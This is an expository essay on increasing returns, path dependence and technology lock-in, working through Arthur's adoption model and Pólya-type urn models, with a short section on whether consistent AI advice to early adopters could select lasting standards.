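# Increasing returns, path dependence and whether early AI advice could select lasting standards

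## What does it mean for a small early event to select a lasting standard?

Some technologies, practices and rules become more attractive as more people adopt them. When several such options compete, a chance event early on can determine which one everyone ends up using. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983) introduced the problem with an imaginary island where cars all arrive at about the same time. There is no rule about which side of the road to use, and the drivers have no preference. At first some drive on the left and some on the right. But it is safer to drive on the side that most others use, so each driver who settles on the left gives the next driver a reason to do the same. Small events, such as a dog running into the road or the timing of a few traffic lights, may put one side far enough ahead that the remaining drivers adopt it too.

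Economists would say that each side of the road shows increasing returns to adoption, meaning that an option is worth more to the next adopter when more people have already adopted it. The side that wins becomes a standard, an option that most users share and that others must match to work with them. The process shows path dependence because its outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on preferences, costs and quality. It ends in lock-in, where new adopters keep choosing the leading option and small incentives no longer change their choice. For example, no sensible driver would accept a modest payment to change sides. Arthur added that nobody could have predicted the winning side even with full knowledge of the drivers' preferences, and that a later visitor would be wrong to conclude that it won because it was better.

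In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall saw that where firms gain by growing, the market goes to whichever "first gets a good start", as the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* recounts, but he could not say which firm that would be. Arthur (1994), in *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, dates his own answer to this problem to a few weeks in the autumn of 1979, when he began to treat the growth of a market as a sequence of self-reinforcing chance events. He then met Paul David, an economic historian with similar ideas, at Stanford. For the sake of argument, David raised the usual objection that if there were a better alternative, people would be using it. David went on to write *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), a short article on the typewriter keyboard that made path dependence a familiar term among economists. Arthur's paper went from journal to journal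 for six years before it appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

David later gave tighter definitions of path dependence and lock-in. Some processes eventually settle into the same long-run pattern wherever they start. Probability theorists call these processes ergodic, and David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, calls a process path-dependent if it is not ergodic. He says a process is locked in when it enters a region that it cannot leave without an outside shock or a change in the underlying relations between the people involved. The island has two such regions, everyone on the left and everyone on the right. Both exist before the first car arrives, because drivers need to match one another. The dog only starts the sequence that leads into one of them, and a small event selects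 a standard in this limited sense. Where there is only one such region and every starting point leads into it, no accident can change the final outcome.

### Where increasing returns come from

Adoption can lead to more adoption for reasons other than the safety of driving with the majority. One is learning by using. Makers learn from a technology in service and use what they learn to build better versions. In Arthur's example, supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once actual designs had spent time in the air. A rival that hasn't been built can't improve this way, even if its design is more promising.

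Unit costs can also fall as sales grow. *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (Arthur, 1996) reports that the first disk of Microsoft's Windows cost $50 million and each later disk $3. The average cost is therefore about $53 a copy for a million copies and about $4 for fifty million. The next buyer gains only if the seller passes on some of the saving, and a seller who already dominates the market may prefer to keep it.

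With network effects, the gain goes directly to users. For example, a railway company that lays its track to the same gauge (the width between the rails) as its neighbours can run trains straight through onto their lines. The economic historian Puffert reports in his overview of path dependence that new railways have therefore nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers would have favoured a different one.

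Railways also depend on complementary equipment. Wheels must fit the track, and a railway almost never replaces all its track and rolling stock at once, so it replaces worn-out parts with new ones of the same gauge. The gauge can therefore outlast all the original equipment. Skills have a similar effect. An airline that has trained its pilots and mechanics on Airbus aircraft only needs to refresh their training for the next Airbus model, but would have to start again with a different make. David based his account of the keyboard on this kind of link between typewriters and the people who had learned to type on them.

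Expectations are the least tangible source of increasing returns, and perhaps the quickest to act. Suppose the islanders hear on Sunday that everyone will keep right from Monday. Drivers who believe the news do best to keep right on Monday, even if most cars kept left all week. David observed that a system could triumph merely because its buyers expected it to, and Arthur concluded in his 1989 article that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse. Because expectations concern future adoptions, whereas learning and unit costs depend on past ones, a forecast of the winner can help to produce that winner if enough people hear and believe it.

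### Why most early accidents leave no trace

Many markets instead have diminishing returns, where each adoption makes the next one less attractive. Hydroelectric power is the usual example. Builders take the best dam sites first, so every later dam costs more for the power it yields. If some accident sets off an early rush into hydropower, the good sites run out sooner, the next station becomes expensive, and its builders turn to oil, which corrects the rush. Coffee plantations behave in much the same way, because a planter who expands eventually has to use poorer land. In these markets, small accidents average out and different histories lead to roughly the same division of the market, which an observer who knows costs and preferences can predict.

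There is also a middle case, in which an option is worth the same however many people use it. Nothing then corrects or enlarges an early lead, and later adoptions dilute it. For example, after 100 coin tosses, the typical gap between heads and tails is about 10, or 10 per cent of the tosses. After 10,000, the gap has grown to about 100, but that is only 1 per cent of the tosses.

Increasing returns remove both protections. An early lead makes the leading option more attractive, so later adopters add to the lead instead of diluting it. Arthur noted, however, that two technologies can go on sharing a market if the gains from learning run out and returns level off before one is far enough ahead. He also wrote in 1996 that technology comes in waves, and that a lock-in lasts only as long as its wave. Whether increasing returns produce a lasting standard therefore depends on how strong they are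 and how long they continue.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Accounts of famous standards often conflate three claims: that early events mattered, that the outcome is hard to change, and that it is worse than an available alternative. On Arthur's island, the first two hold but the third fails, because left and right serve equally well. Liebowitz and Margolis, the best-known critics of the literature, tell a version in *Path Dependence* (1998) in which all three could hold. Most of their drivers would mildly prefer the right, but one early driver keeps left, perhaps to avoid a puddle from a leaking horse trough. Others see him and decide that the left is now safer, and eventually everybody drives on the side that most of them like less. Liebowitz and Margolis then warn that this story relies heavily on "it could happen".

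An inferior standard can also become entrenched without any accident. Arthur considered a market in which all adopters have the same tastes and option A is the better choice for the first of them. The first adopter chooses A, which improves it and gives the second even more reason to choose it, so nobody adopts B. This outcome is predictable and doesn't depend on the order in which people arrive. Yet if B would have improved faster with use, everyone may end up worse off than if they had all started with B. An adviser who recommended A would not have changed the outcome, but one who persuaded enough people to start with B might have changed it a great deal.

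The dispute is mostly about what counts as an "available alternative". Liebowitz and Margolis sort path dependence into three degrees. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm, like a lifelong habit of parting one's hair on the left. In the second, people come to regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it. In the third, people fail to make an improvement that is or once was feasible, and whose benefits exceed all the costs of achieving it. They consider only the third degree a market failure, and they found no empirical support for it in private markets.

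David objected that the test is too lenient. People are right to keep a standard when switching would cost more than staying, but early choices may have created that switching cost, and a different start might have avoided it. Both views fit the history of railway gauge. Over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which the engineer George Stephenson carried over from the coal tramways where he had gained his experience. Puffert reports that many railway engineers today would choose a broader gauge if the choice were still open, but do not think the gain worth the expense of conversion. Liebowitz and Margolis ask the right question for a government deciding whether to rebuild its railways, but David's is more useful for anyone deciding how much care an early choice deserves, because at that stage nobody has yet invested in a standard.

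Liebowitz and Margolis use "lock-in" only for being stuck with something bad, or at least shut out from something better, while David and Arthur use it for good and bad outcomes alike. The neutral sense is preferable because it leaves the quality of a standard as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

### Small events, nudges and the question about AI

A small event is an unplanned early occurrence, too minor for an observer's model to include, that shifts a few adoptions. The definition depends on the observer. Arthur held that someone with infinitely detailed knowledge of the island could presumably have worked out the winning side in advance, so "chance" here means what the observer cannot see. A nudge is a small push towards one option from an identifiable source, such as the ferry company giving every arriving driver a leaflet that recommends the left. The literature does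 not always separate the two. Arthur counted "a timely lobbying effort" among the small events that might tip freight from rail to road, though lobbying has an identifiable source.

The dog and the leaflet may shift the same number of drivers, and so have the same final effect, but they call for different evidence. A dog is as likely to send cars to the right as to the left, and the next dog may reverse the first one's effect. The leaflet pushes all its readers the same way. An observer who knows about it can count the readers and include them in the model, and the ferry company can change the wording. But people may distrust a leaflet, and a rival company may print its own. Arthur's 1983 model excludes such contests by assuming that the competing technologies are open to all and that nobody manipulates the choice between them. So even a well-documented case in which an accident decided a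 standard would not prove that a deliberate push could have done so.

The timing of a deliberate nudge matters as much as the timing of an accident. Arthur advised governments with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the start, because a small subsidy will not bring back an option that the market has already excluded.

An AI system that recommends one option to many people is an unusual source of nudges, because its users can identify it, yet it may lean towards an option without anyone having intended that. Suppose that thousands of new firms each have to choose a format for storing their records. If they choose separately, some will overrate one format and some another, and many of these errors will cancel. The remaining lead will grow far more slowly than the number of firms, as the gap between heads and tails does over many coin tosses. If the firms instead consult a few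 AI systems that lean the same way, their errors need not cancel. Such consistent advice can give one format a lead that grows in proportion to the number of firms that follow the advice.

Consistent AI advice to early adopters would select a lasting standard if it led them to a different one from the standard that the same people, facing the same options, would have reached without it. Even if AI systems all favour the same option, this can happen only if adopters act on the advice while the contest is still open, and if increasing returns are strong enough to preserve the option's lead after the advice changes or stops. The advice must also differ from what the adopters would have done anyway, which is easy to overlook when a system recommends an option that is already popular. A shared preference among the systems is not necessarily a mistake, since systems that favour the better option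 could keep adopters from settling on a worse one by accident.

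## How does Arthur's adoption model turn chance into lock-in?

The island story doesn't show how far ahead one option must get before its lead becomes permanent. Arthur worked this out with a model in which people choose one at a time between two technologies, A and B. Each person starts with an obsolete machine and, when it breaks down, must immediately replace it. They pick whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and stay with it.

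Half of these people are R-agents, who prefer A when neither technology has any users. The other half are S-agents, who prefer B. The value of a technology depends on the adopter's own taste and on the number of earlier adopters:

| | Value of technology A | Value of technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-agent | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already adopted A and B. The constants aR, bR, aS and bS are the values before anyone has adopted either technology, so aR is larger than bR, and bS is larger than aS. r and s measure how much each earlier adoption adds to a technology's value for R-agents and S-agents. Returns are increasing if r and s are positive, diminishing if they are negative, and constant if they are zero. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement of the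 1989 version, has the same table.

Chance enters only through the order in which people arrive. Arthur imagined an observer who knows every value in the table but not when each old machine will fail. To this observer, the next person is as likely to be an R-agent as an S-agent. The small events are whatever made one machine fail before another. Nobody in the model makes a mistake, because everyone knows what both technologies are currently worth.

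### How far ahead is far enough

The adoption lead is the number of adopters of A minus the number of adopters of B, or nA − nB. Under increasing returns, an R-agent gives up A for B when

bR + r·nB > aR + r·nA, which means nA − nB < −(aR − bR)/r.

An S-agent gives up B for A when

aS + s·nA > bS + s·nB, which means nA − nB > (bS − aS)/s.

These two values of the adoption lead are the lock-in barriers. Beyond either one, even agents who would otherwise prefer the rival choose the leader. Each barrier's distance from zero is the strength of those agents' preference for the rival divided by the value they place on one more adoption. A therefore needs a larger lead to lock in if S-agents strongly prefer B, and a smaller one if they care a lot about popularity.

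Suppose R-agents value A at $50 and B at $40 before anyone has adopted either, while S-agents value A at $20 and B at $50. Each adoption of a technology adds $1 to its value for both types, and a tie goes to the more popular technology. R-agents will then switch to B once it is 10 adopters ahead, and S-agents will switch to A once it is 30 ahead. Until one of those leads is reached, R-agents choose A and S-agents choose B, so A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival. Once A is 30 ahead, the next person chooses A whatever their type, and A's lead keeps growing because each adoption makes it more attractive.

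The lead is a random walk, a quantity that moves up and down by chance, and the barriers are absorbing, which means the lead never returns after reaching one. If the supply of adopters is endless, the lead reaches a barrier with probability one. Both technologies would stay in use only if adopters arrived in an extraordinary order, such as S, R, S, R for ever. In a finite market, the adopters may run out before the lead reaches a barrier.

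### The odds of each outcome

A's chance of winning follows from the distances to the barriers. While the contest is open, the lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one. A's chance at any lead is therefore the average of its chances at the two neighbouring leads. This means that the chance rises in a straight line, from zero at B's barrier to one at A's barrier. The contest starts at a lead of zero, so A's chance is the distance to B's barrier divided by the whole distance between the barriers:

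A's chance = [(aR − bR)/r] / [(aR − bR)/r + (bS − aS)/s] = s(aR − bR) / [s(aR − bR) + r(bS − aS)].

In the example, A's chance of winning is 10/40, or one in four, because A has to get 30 ahead while B only has to get 10 ahead. If the distances are not whole numbers, the exact chance differs slightly from the formula.

The 1983 working paper gives a different formula, with numerator r(aS − bS) and denominator s(aR − bR) + r(aS − bS), which must be a slip. The term aS − bS is negative, and correcting its sign gives three in four for the example, which is B's chance rather than A's. An extreme case confirms the error. If R-agents barely prefer A, they switch to B almost as soon as it takes the lead, so A's chance should be close to zero. The formula derived above gives that result, but the printed one, with its sign corrected, gives nearly one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with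 increasing returns* also gives B's chance in place of A's when the two types are equally common, although its formula for unequal numbers is right.

The straight line also shows how much one small event matters. If the first person to arrive is an R-agent, A's chance becomes 11/40, or 27.5 per cent. If it is an S-agent, A's chance becomes 9/40, or 22.5 per cent. The breakdown that decides who comes first therefore changes A's chance by five percentage points. Whether a later arrival is an R-agent or an S-agent makes the same five-point difference, provided neither technology has reached its barrier. Early events matter more in this model only because one technology may reach its barrier before later events happen.

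Weaker increasing returns delay lock-in without changing which technology is likely to win, if they weaken equally for both types of adopter. For a random walk with equal chances of moving up or down, the average number of steps before it reaches a barrier is the product of its starting distances from the two barriers. In the example, that is 10 × 30, or 300 adoptions. If each adoption added only 50 cents, the barriers would be 20 and 60 away. A's chance would still be one in four, but the contest would last for 1,200 adoptions on average.

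The odds are much more sensitive to the mix of adopters. Arthur noted that when one type is more common, the random walk drifts in that type's favour. If 55 per cent of arrivals are R-agents instead of 50 per cent, A's chance under the general formula rises from 25 per cent to about 87 per cent. Small events matter most when the two sides are closely matched, and a modest but persistent imbalance can outweigh them.

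Arthur acknowledged that the most common real case of lock-in fits none of his illustrative models. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and the conditions later change. In the example, this corresponds to a queue of 30 R-agents followed only by S-agents. The S-agents all choose A, although they would all have chosen B if the two had started level. An observer who knew the order of the queue could have predicted this from the start.

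### Diminishing and constant returns

Now suppose that each adoption lowers the value of a technology by $1. R-agents still start by choosing A, but they turn to B once A is 10 adoptions ahead, because A has lost too much of its value. S-agents turn to A once B is 30 ahead. These two points are reflecting barriers: when the lead reaches either one, both types choose the technology that is behind, so the lead can't grow any further. After 10,000 adoptions, A's share of the market must be between 49.85 and 50.05 per cent, whatever order the agents arrive in.

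Under constant returns, R-agents always choose A and S-agents always choose B, so the lead wanders without barriers. It typically grows only with the square root of the number of adopters, as in the coin tosses described earlier, so the market again approaches an even split. The split is even only because the two types are equally common.

### Efficiency, flexibility, predictability and ergodicity

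Arthur compared the three cases on four properties, which he defined as follows.

- An outcome is **efficient** if adopters never take a version of a technology that is worth less to them than one they left unused. The unused versions include those that further adoption would have produced.
- It is **flexible** if a very small change in the value of one technology, made at any stage, can still affect how many people choose A or B at some later stage.
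- It is **predictable** if an observer can write down a forecast of the market shares in advance, and the error shrinks to zero as the market grows.
- It is **ergodic**, and so not path-dependent in David's sense, if different small events almost certainly lead to the same long-run market shares.

| Returns to adoption | Necessarily efficient | Necessarily flexible | Predictable | Ergodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
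| Constant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | No | No | No | No |

Constant returns lack only flexibility. If an R-agent always values A at $10 more than B, a subsidy of a few cents for B changes nobody's choice. Under diminishing returns, the same subsidy moves a barrier that the lead keeps reaching, so it changes how many agents adopt each technology, even though the long-run shares stay the same.

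Under increasing returns, inflexibility grows over time. At A's barrier, S-agents are only just willing to choose A. By the time A is 130 ahead, they value it at $100 more than B, so a subsidy for B would have to make up that difference. The observer can predict that one technology will take the whole market and can calculate the odds, but can't predict which one.

The "No" for efficiency in the table means only that nothing guarantees a good outcome. In the example, A is initially worth $35 to the average adopter and B is worth $45. Both improve at the same rate, so people would do better on average if everyone chose B. B wins three times in four. In general, if both types of adopter are equally common and gain equally from each adoption, the odds favour the technology with the higher average value, but chance can still select the other one. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns,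 and Lock-In*, his introduction to the 1989 article, Page credits Arthur with making conditional the belief that markets choose the best technology. This is a weaker claim than that markets usually choose badly.

But when one type of agent is more common than the other, the odds of winning no longer follow average value. With 55 per cent R-agents, B is still worth $8 more than A to the average adopter, yet A wins about 87 per cent of the time. R-agents prefer A only mildly, but they arrive slightly more often, which is usually enough to carry A to its barrier. Because this inferior outcome is fairly predictable, a bad standard is not good evidence that it won by accident.

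### Adopters who look ahead or wait

Arthur asked whether weaker assumptions would change his results and answered with "a qualified no". The mechanism still works with more than two technologies, and he expected it to work when everyone's tastes differ. In that case there is no sharp barrier, and more and more people switch as the lead grows. Foresight among adopters makes a bigger difference than either of these changes.

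In the basic model, adopters lose nothing by ignoring the future, because they buy a fixed version of a technology that later adoptions neither improve nor harm. That assumption is reasonable for a steam engine, but not for a record format, whose value depends on how many people will use it in later years. Suppose adopters gain the extra $1 for every other user, past or future, and 1,000 people will eventually choose. An S-agent who expects everyone else to choose A will also choose A, because nearly $1,000 from shared use outweighs a $30 preference for B. If everyone expects the same technology to win, whether A or B, it wins from the first adoption without having to build a lead.

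Arthur thought that even expectations "founded on very little" could become self-fulfilling in this way. He presented this as likely rather than proven, because the outcome depends on how people form and revise their expectations.

Foresight can also help people escape a bad standard. Imagine ten firms that use an old standard and would all gain if they all moved to a new one. They decide in turn, and each knows what the others want. The tenth firm will move if the other nine have moved. The ninth firm knows this, so it will move if the first eight have moved. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, so the first moves because it can count on the rest to follow.

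This argument fails if firms are unsure what the others want. The first to switch might end up alone on the new standard, so each may keep the old one even though all of them would welcome the change. Economists call this excess inertia. Talking beforehand can remove some of the doubt, but it would not settle the contest between R-agents and S-agents, who disagree about which technology is better.

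Arthur's adopters also can't wait. He left open what would happen if they could, but the incentives are fairly clear. People who can keep an old machine running for another year have a reason to wait and see which technology pulls ahead. Those who move first to a new standard also bear most of the burden of temporary incompatibility. The contest would probably take longer, and the people who could not wait would in effect choose for the rest. A market may also abandon a standard too readily, because once enough people have moved, those who stayed are stranded, and the people who moved do not bear that harm.

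### Technologies with owners

Nobody in the basic model owns A or B, so nobody can cut the price of one to win adopters. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, studied technologies that have a sponsor, someone who holds the rights to the technology and is therefore willing to invest in promoting it. Sponsors may accept losses at first in the hope of profiting once their technology has won.

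The running example shows why this can be profitable. Suppose a company owns A, while B has no owner and sells at cost. The company could offer the first buyer a $30 discount, the second $29, and so on down to $1 for the thirtieth. These discounts are just enough to attract S-agents, so everyone chooses A, at a total cost to the company of $465. After that, A needs no discount. When A is 100 ahead, S-agents value it at $70 more than B, and seven sales at that premium would more than repay the initial loss. Chance no longer decides which technology wins, and the company has established the one that is worth less on average.

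Katz and Shapiro reached a similar conclusion with a model in which two groups of buyers choose, one after the other, between incompatible technologies. If only one technology has a sponsor, it may win even if it is inferior. If neither has one, the technology that is better today is likely to dominate, because nobody can profit from supporting its rival until it becomes the better one. This second result fits the basic model's account of adopters who consider only present value.

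*An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller* (2003) tested this theory in a laboratory, with participants playing two competing sellers and two successive groups of buyers. The buyers behaved much as the theory predicts, but the evidence for its predictions as a whole was mixed. The buyers' behaviour alone is not enough to confirm the theory, because a model of sponsorship also needs sellers who set prices with later buyers in mind.

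But price competition does not always end in dominance. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) examined firms that set prices and decide whether to make their products compatible. When the products are compatible, users of either one benefit from the users of both, so having more customers no longer makes one product more useful than the other. If one firm gets ahead, it may prefer to end compatibility. The smaller firm responds with low prices, which narrow the gap until both firms want compatible products again. This keeps either firm from dominating in the long run, as long as network effects are not too strong.

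These results leave less room for chance than the basic model does. An owner with enough money can respond to an unlucky run of arrivals, and an owner who is behind can try to catch up before the rival's lead becomes permanent. The order of arrival should matter most for technologies and practices that nobody owns.

### Returns that level off

Lasting lock-in depends most on the assumption that each new adoption adds as much value as the last, without limit. Arthur allowed for market sharing, and the running example shows how it can arise when returns level off. Suppose each technology stops improving after 20 adoptions. Popularity can then add at most $20 to the value of A, which is less than the $30 by which S-agents prefer B. S-agents will never choose A, so A can no longer take the whole market. B still can, but only if it gets far enough ahead while A has few adoptions. Otherwise both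 technologies reach their limit, R-agents go on choosing A, S-agents go on choosing B, and the market splits evenly. If the limit were $8, popularity could not outweigh either type's preference, and no order of arrival could produce lock-in.

Strong differences between adopters have a similar effect. Arthur's example is two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, which shared the market up to the 1920s. The ring worked well with a narrow range of cotton grades, while the less efficient mule could handle a wider range. Manufacturers had access to different qualities of raw cotton, so neither machine was the better choice for all of them.

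Returns can also keep growing but too slowly to guarantee lock-in. Arthur observed that the barriers may move apart as the market grows, and that adopters may never switch if the barriers move fast enough. For example, suppose that value rises by the same amount each time the number of users doubles. The thousandth adoption then adds far less than the tenth, and an S-agent will switch to A only when A has some fixed multiple of B's users. If that multiple is one and a half, A needs 60 per cent of the market. After 100 adoptions, that is a lead of 20, which is quite possible by chance. After 10,000 adoptions, it is a lead of 2,000, while the typical lead is only about 100. A market that has not locked in early may therefore never do so.

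Lock-in is certain in the basic model only if a fixed lead influences adopters as much in a market of a million users as in a market of a hundred. That may hold if each user adds the same benefit, but it is less plausible if the gains come from learning that eventually runs out. Urn models better describe adoption when people respond to an option's market share instead of its absolute lead.

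## What do urn models show about timing and final market shares?

An urn model treats a market as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for one adopter, and its colour shows which option that person chose. The colours already in the urn set the odds for the next choice. The simplest version is the Pólya urn. The mathematician George Pólya introduced it to describe the spread of infectious disease, among other things, according to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007). The urn starts with one ball for option A and one for option B. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with a new ball of the same colour. In market terms, each newcomer asks one randomly chosen adopter what they use and copies them.

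The first draw is as likely to be A as B. If it is A, the urn then holds two A balls and one B, so the next draw is A with probability 2/3. Two A draws in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. So do two B draws, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After three draws, the urn has gained 0, 1, 2 or 3 A balls, each with probability 1/4. The pattern continues, so when the urn holds 100 balls, any number of A balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely.

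A's share has no tendency to rise or fall. If A has three of four balls, its share goes to 80 per cent with probability 3/4 and to 60 per cent with probability 1/4, so the average is still 75 per cent. Each new ball also matters less than the one before. The first draw moves A's share by 17 percentage points, but a draw from an urn of 1,000 balls moves it by less than a tenth of a point. The share therefore settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Pemantle notes that economists have called this random limit "lock-in". However, newcomers go on choosing both options, and the chance that one of them ends up with more than 99 per cent of the market is only 2 per cent.

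### One extra adopter, early or late

Suppose someone adds an extra A ball before the first draw, so that the urn starts with two A balls and one B ball. The probability that A's final share falls below any level x is then x², so A has a 1/4 chance of ending below one half and a 75 per cent chance of a final majority. If the person instead waits until the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, the extra ball gives A a 54 per cent chance of a final majority. Raising that chance to 75 per cent at this stage would take seven extra A balls, compared with one at the start.

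One adopter's effect on the odds shrinks roughly with the square root of the market's size, so an adopter who arrives when the market is 100 times larger has about a tenth of the influence. In Arthur's random-walk model, every arrival before lock-in changes the odds by the same amount. The urn model differs because people respond to market shares, and one adopter is a large share of a small market. An early adopter's influence can also last. If the first draw from an urn with one ball of each colour is A, every later adopter, even the millionth, has a 2/3 chance of choosing A, given no information about the draws in between.

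Two markets with the same shares can be at very different stages of growth. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour can end with almost any mix, but if it starts with 50 of each, each colour's final share will be between 40 and 60 per cent about 19 times in 20. In *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, Franchini (2025) therefore advises keeping the present share separate from the amount of growth still to come.

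Although timing matters, the order of a given set of draws does not affect the urn's final contents. The sequences A-A-B, A-B-A and B-A-A each have a probability of 1/12, and they all leave the same balls in the urn. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, argues that the Pólya urn is not path-dependent, because only the set of past events matters. It is still path-dependent in David's sense, because different runs settle at different shares. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1985), in *Exchangeable Urn Processes*, proved that, within a general class of urns, only the Pólya urn makes every order of the same draws equally likely, apart from urns whose draws are independent or all the same. This is consistent with the timing example, because swapping two past draws leaves the urn unchanged, while adding an extra ball early changes the odds of every later draw.

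### Stable and unstable shares

In a Pólya urn, the probability that the next adopter picks A equals A's present share. In other markets, this probability may respond more or less strongly to A's share. The urn function gives the probability for every possible share. On a graph with A's present share on the horizontal axis and the probability on the vertical axis, the Pólya urn is the diagonal line from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any other urn function is a line or curve that can be compared with this diagonal.

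Where the curve lies above the diagonal, newcomers choose A more often than existing adopters did, so A's share tends to rise. Where it lies below, A's share tends to fall. If x is A's share of n balls and f(x) is the urn function, the average change in the next step is

(f(x) − x)/(n + 1).

A's share can settle only where the curve meets the diagonal. If the curve crosses from above to below at 70 per cent, that share is stable, because newcomers favour A enough to raise its share from 65 per cent but not enough to keep it at 75 per cent. If the curve instead crosses from below to above, the share is unstable, because small movements away from it tend to grow. An S-shaped curve can cross the diagonal three times, with an unstable share between two stable ones. Mori and Hisakado (2018), in *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns*, link this shape to markets in which early chance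 decides which technology dominates.

In *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes* (1980), Hill, Lane and Sudderth proved that if the curve has no jumps, the share is certain to settle at a point where the curve meets the diagonal. If newcomers always have some chance of choosing either option, the share can end at any stable crossing, where the curve is less steep than the diagonal, but never at an unstable one, where it is steeper. In *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (1987), Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski proved similar results and applied them to technology and the location of industry. Each choice in these urns depends on earlier ones, unlike a coin toss, so there may be several stable shares, and early random fluctuations select one of them.

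A curve can also touch the diagonal without crossing it. If the curve lies above the diagonal on both sides, a share below the point of contact drifts up towards that point, while a share above it drifts away. *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?* shows that the share can settle at the point if it approaches slowly enough from below. Close to the point, the gap between the curve and the diagonal must be less than half the share's remaining distance to the point.

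### Weaker, equal and stronger feedback

Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, compare different strengths of feedback. In their model, the attractiveness of each option depends on its number of adopters, and newcomers choose between options in proportion to their attractiveness. A typical case sets attractiveness equal to the number of adopters raised to a power β. Suppose that A has 60 adopters and B has 40:

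| Feedback | Chance that the next adopter picks A | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than proportional (β = 1/2) | 55% | An even split, whatever the start |
| Proportional (β = 1) | 60% | A lasting share that varies from run to run |
| Stronger than proportional (β = 2) | 69% | Either A or B eventually gains every new adopter |

All three rows have positive feedback, because more adopters always make an option more attractive. But when β is 1/2, A holds 60 per cent of the market and attracts only 55 per cent of newcomers, so its share falls.

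Stronger feedback leads to monopoly for a reason that is easier to see if each option has its own clock and gains an adopter whenever the clock rings. The average wait for the next ring is one divided by the option's current attractiveness, and the order of the rings has the same probabilities as the draws from the urn. When β is 2, an option with one adopter waits on average 1 unit of time for its second, 1/4 for its third, 1/9 for its fourth, and so on. These waits add up to only about 1.64, so the option would gain infinitely many adopters in a finite time. The first option to do so leaves its rival with a finite number of adopters forever. When β is 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to more than any limit, so both options keep gaining adopters.

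The first wait makes up 61 per cent of the 1.64 units, which is why the earliest events matter so much. When β is 2, an urn that starts with two A balls and one B ball gives A an 88 per cent chance of eventually gaining every new adopter. If the extra A ball is instead added when the urn holds 50 balls of each kind, A's chance is 57 per cent.

Random sharing under proportional feedback also requires the options to be equally good. Suppose A is twice as attractive as B when they have the same number of adopters. By Franchini's formulas, A's long-run market share is 80 per cent if β is 1/2. If β is 1, A's share approaches 100 per cent, although B still wins an occasional adopter. If β is 2, either option can still win, but A tends to gain ground once it has more than a third of the market. A better option can therefore lose permanently through early luck only when feedback is stronger than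 proportional.

### Asking three earlier adopters

People may also consult several earlier adopters before they choose. *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics*, by Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1991), studied urn models of technology adoption, and Franchini works through a version in which each newcomer asks three randomly chosen adopters. With probability p, the newcomer picks the option that most of the three use. Otherwise, the newcomer picks the other one. If A's share is x, at least two of the three use A with probability 3x² − 2x³, so the urn function is

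f(x) = 1 − p + (2p − 1)(3x² − 2x³).

Suppose that A has 51 per cent of the market. A majority of the three will then use A about 51.5 per cent of the time, because taking a majority multiplies a small lead by about 1.5. But some newcomers go against the majority, which multiplies the lead by 2p − 1. The lead grows only if 1.5 × (2p − 1) is greater than 1, so p must be above 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

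If p, the chance that a newcomer follows the majority, is 80 per cent, an even split is the only stable share. At 85 per cent there are two stable shares, and the leading option ends up with about 69 per cent of the market. At 90 per cent, the leader ends up with about 85 per cent. A small change in p can make a large difference to the final shares. One option takes the whole market only when p is 100 per cent, because otherwise some newcomers always go against the majority.

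A threshold of 5/6 requires less conformity than it suggests, because it includes people who agree with the majority by chance. If two thirds of newcomers copied the majority and the rest tossed a coin, half of the coin-tossers would also agree with the majority, making 5/6 in total. The threshold also depends on how many people each newcomer asks, and falls to about 77 per cent if they ask five. If they ask only one, a lead eventually disappears unless every newcomer copies the person they ask.

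The number of stable shares also determines whether the first adopter has a permanent influence. In Mori and Hisakado's model, which uses a different S-shaped urn function, the first choice's effect on later adopters falls to zero if there is one stable share. If there are two, the effect levels off at the distance between them multiplied by how much the first choice changes the probability of reaching the higher one. For example, if the stable shares are 15 and 85 per cent and the first choice changes that probability by 20 percentage points, it changes the probability that a very late adopter chooses a given standard by 14 points.

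### Positive feedback without lock-in

These examples show that positive feedback does not by itself imply monopoly or lock-in. An early lead lasts only if popularity attracts enough newcomers to maintain the leader's share. Page claims more generally that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. He also points out that history can affect every choice without changing the long-run outcome.

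The long run may, however, be too far away to matter. Pemantle describes Bernard Friedman's urn, in which each draw adds balls of both colours. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, the urn always approaches an even split. Many people find this counterintuitive, and their doubt is justified in practice because a large urn has to grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁵⁰ to halve a small lead in share.

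The three-adopter model gives a more realistic example. When p is 80 per cent, the market has to grow roughly a thousandfold to halve a small lead. An option with 55 per cent of 10,000 adopters would still have about 52.5 per cent when the market reached ten million. The technology could easily become obsolete before the lead disappeared, so a lead that lasts for the life of the market doesn't prove lock-in.

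### Urn functions in real markets

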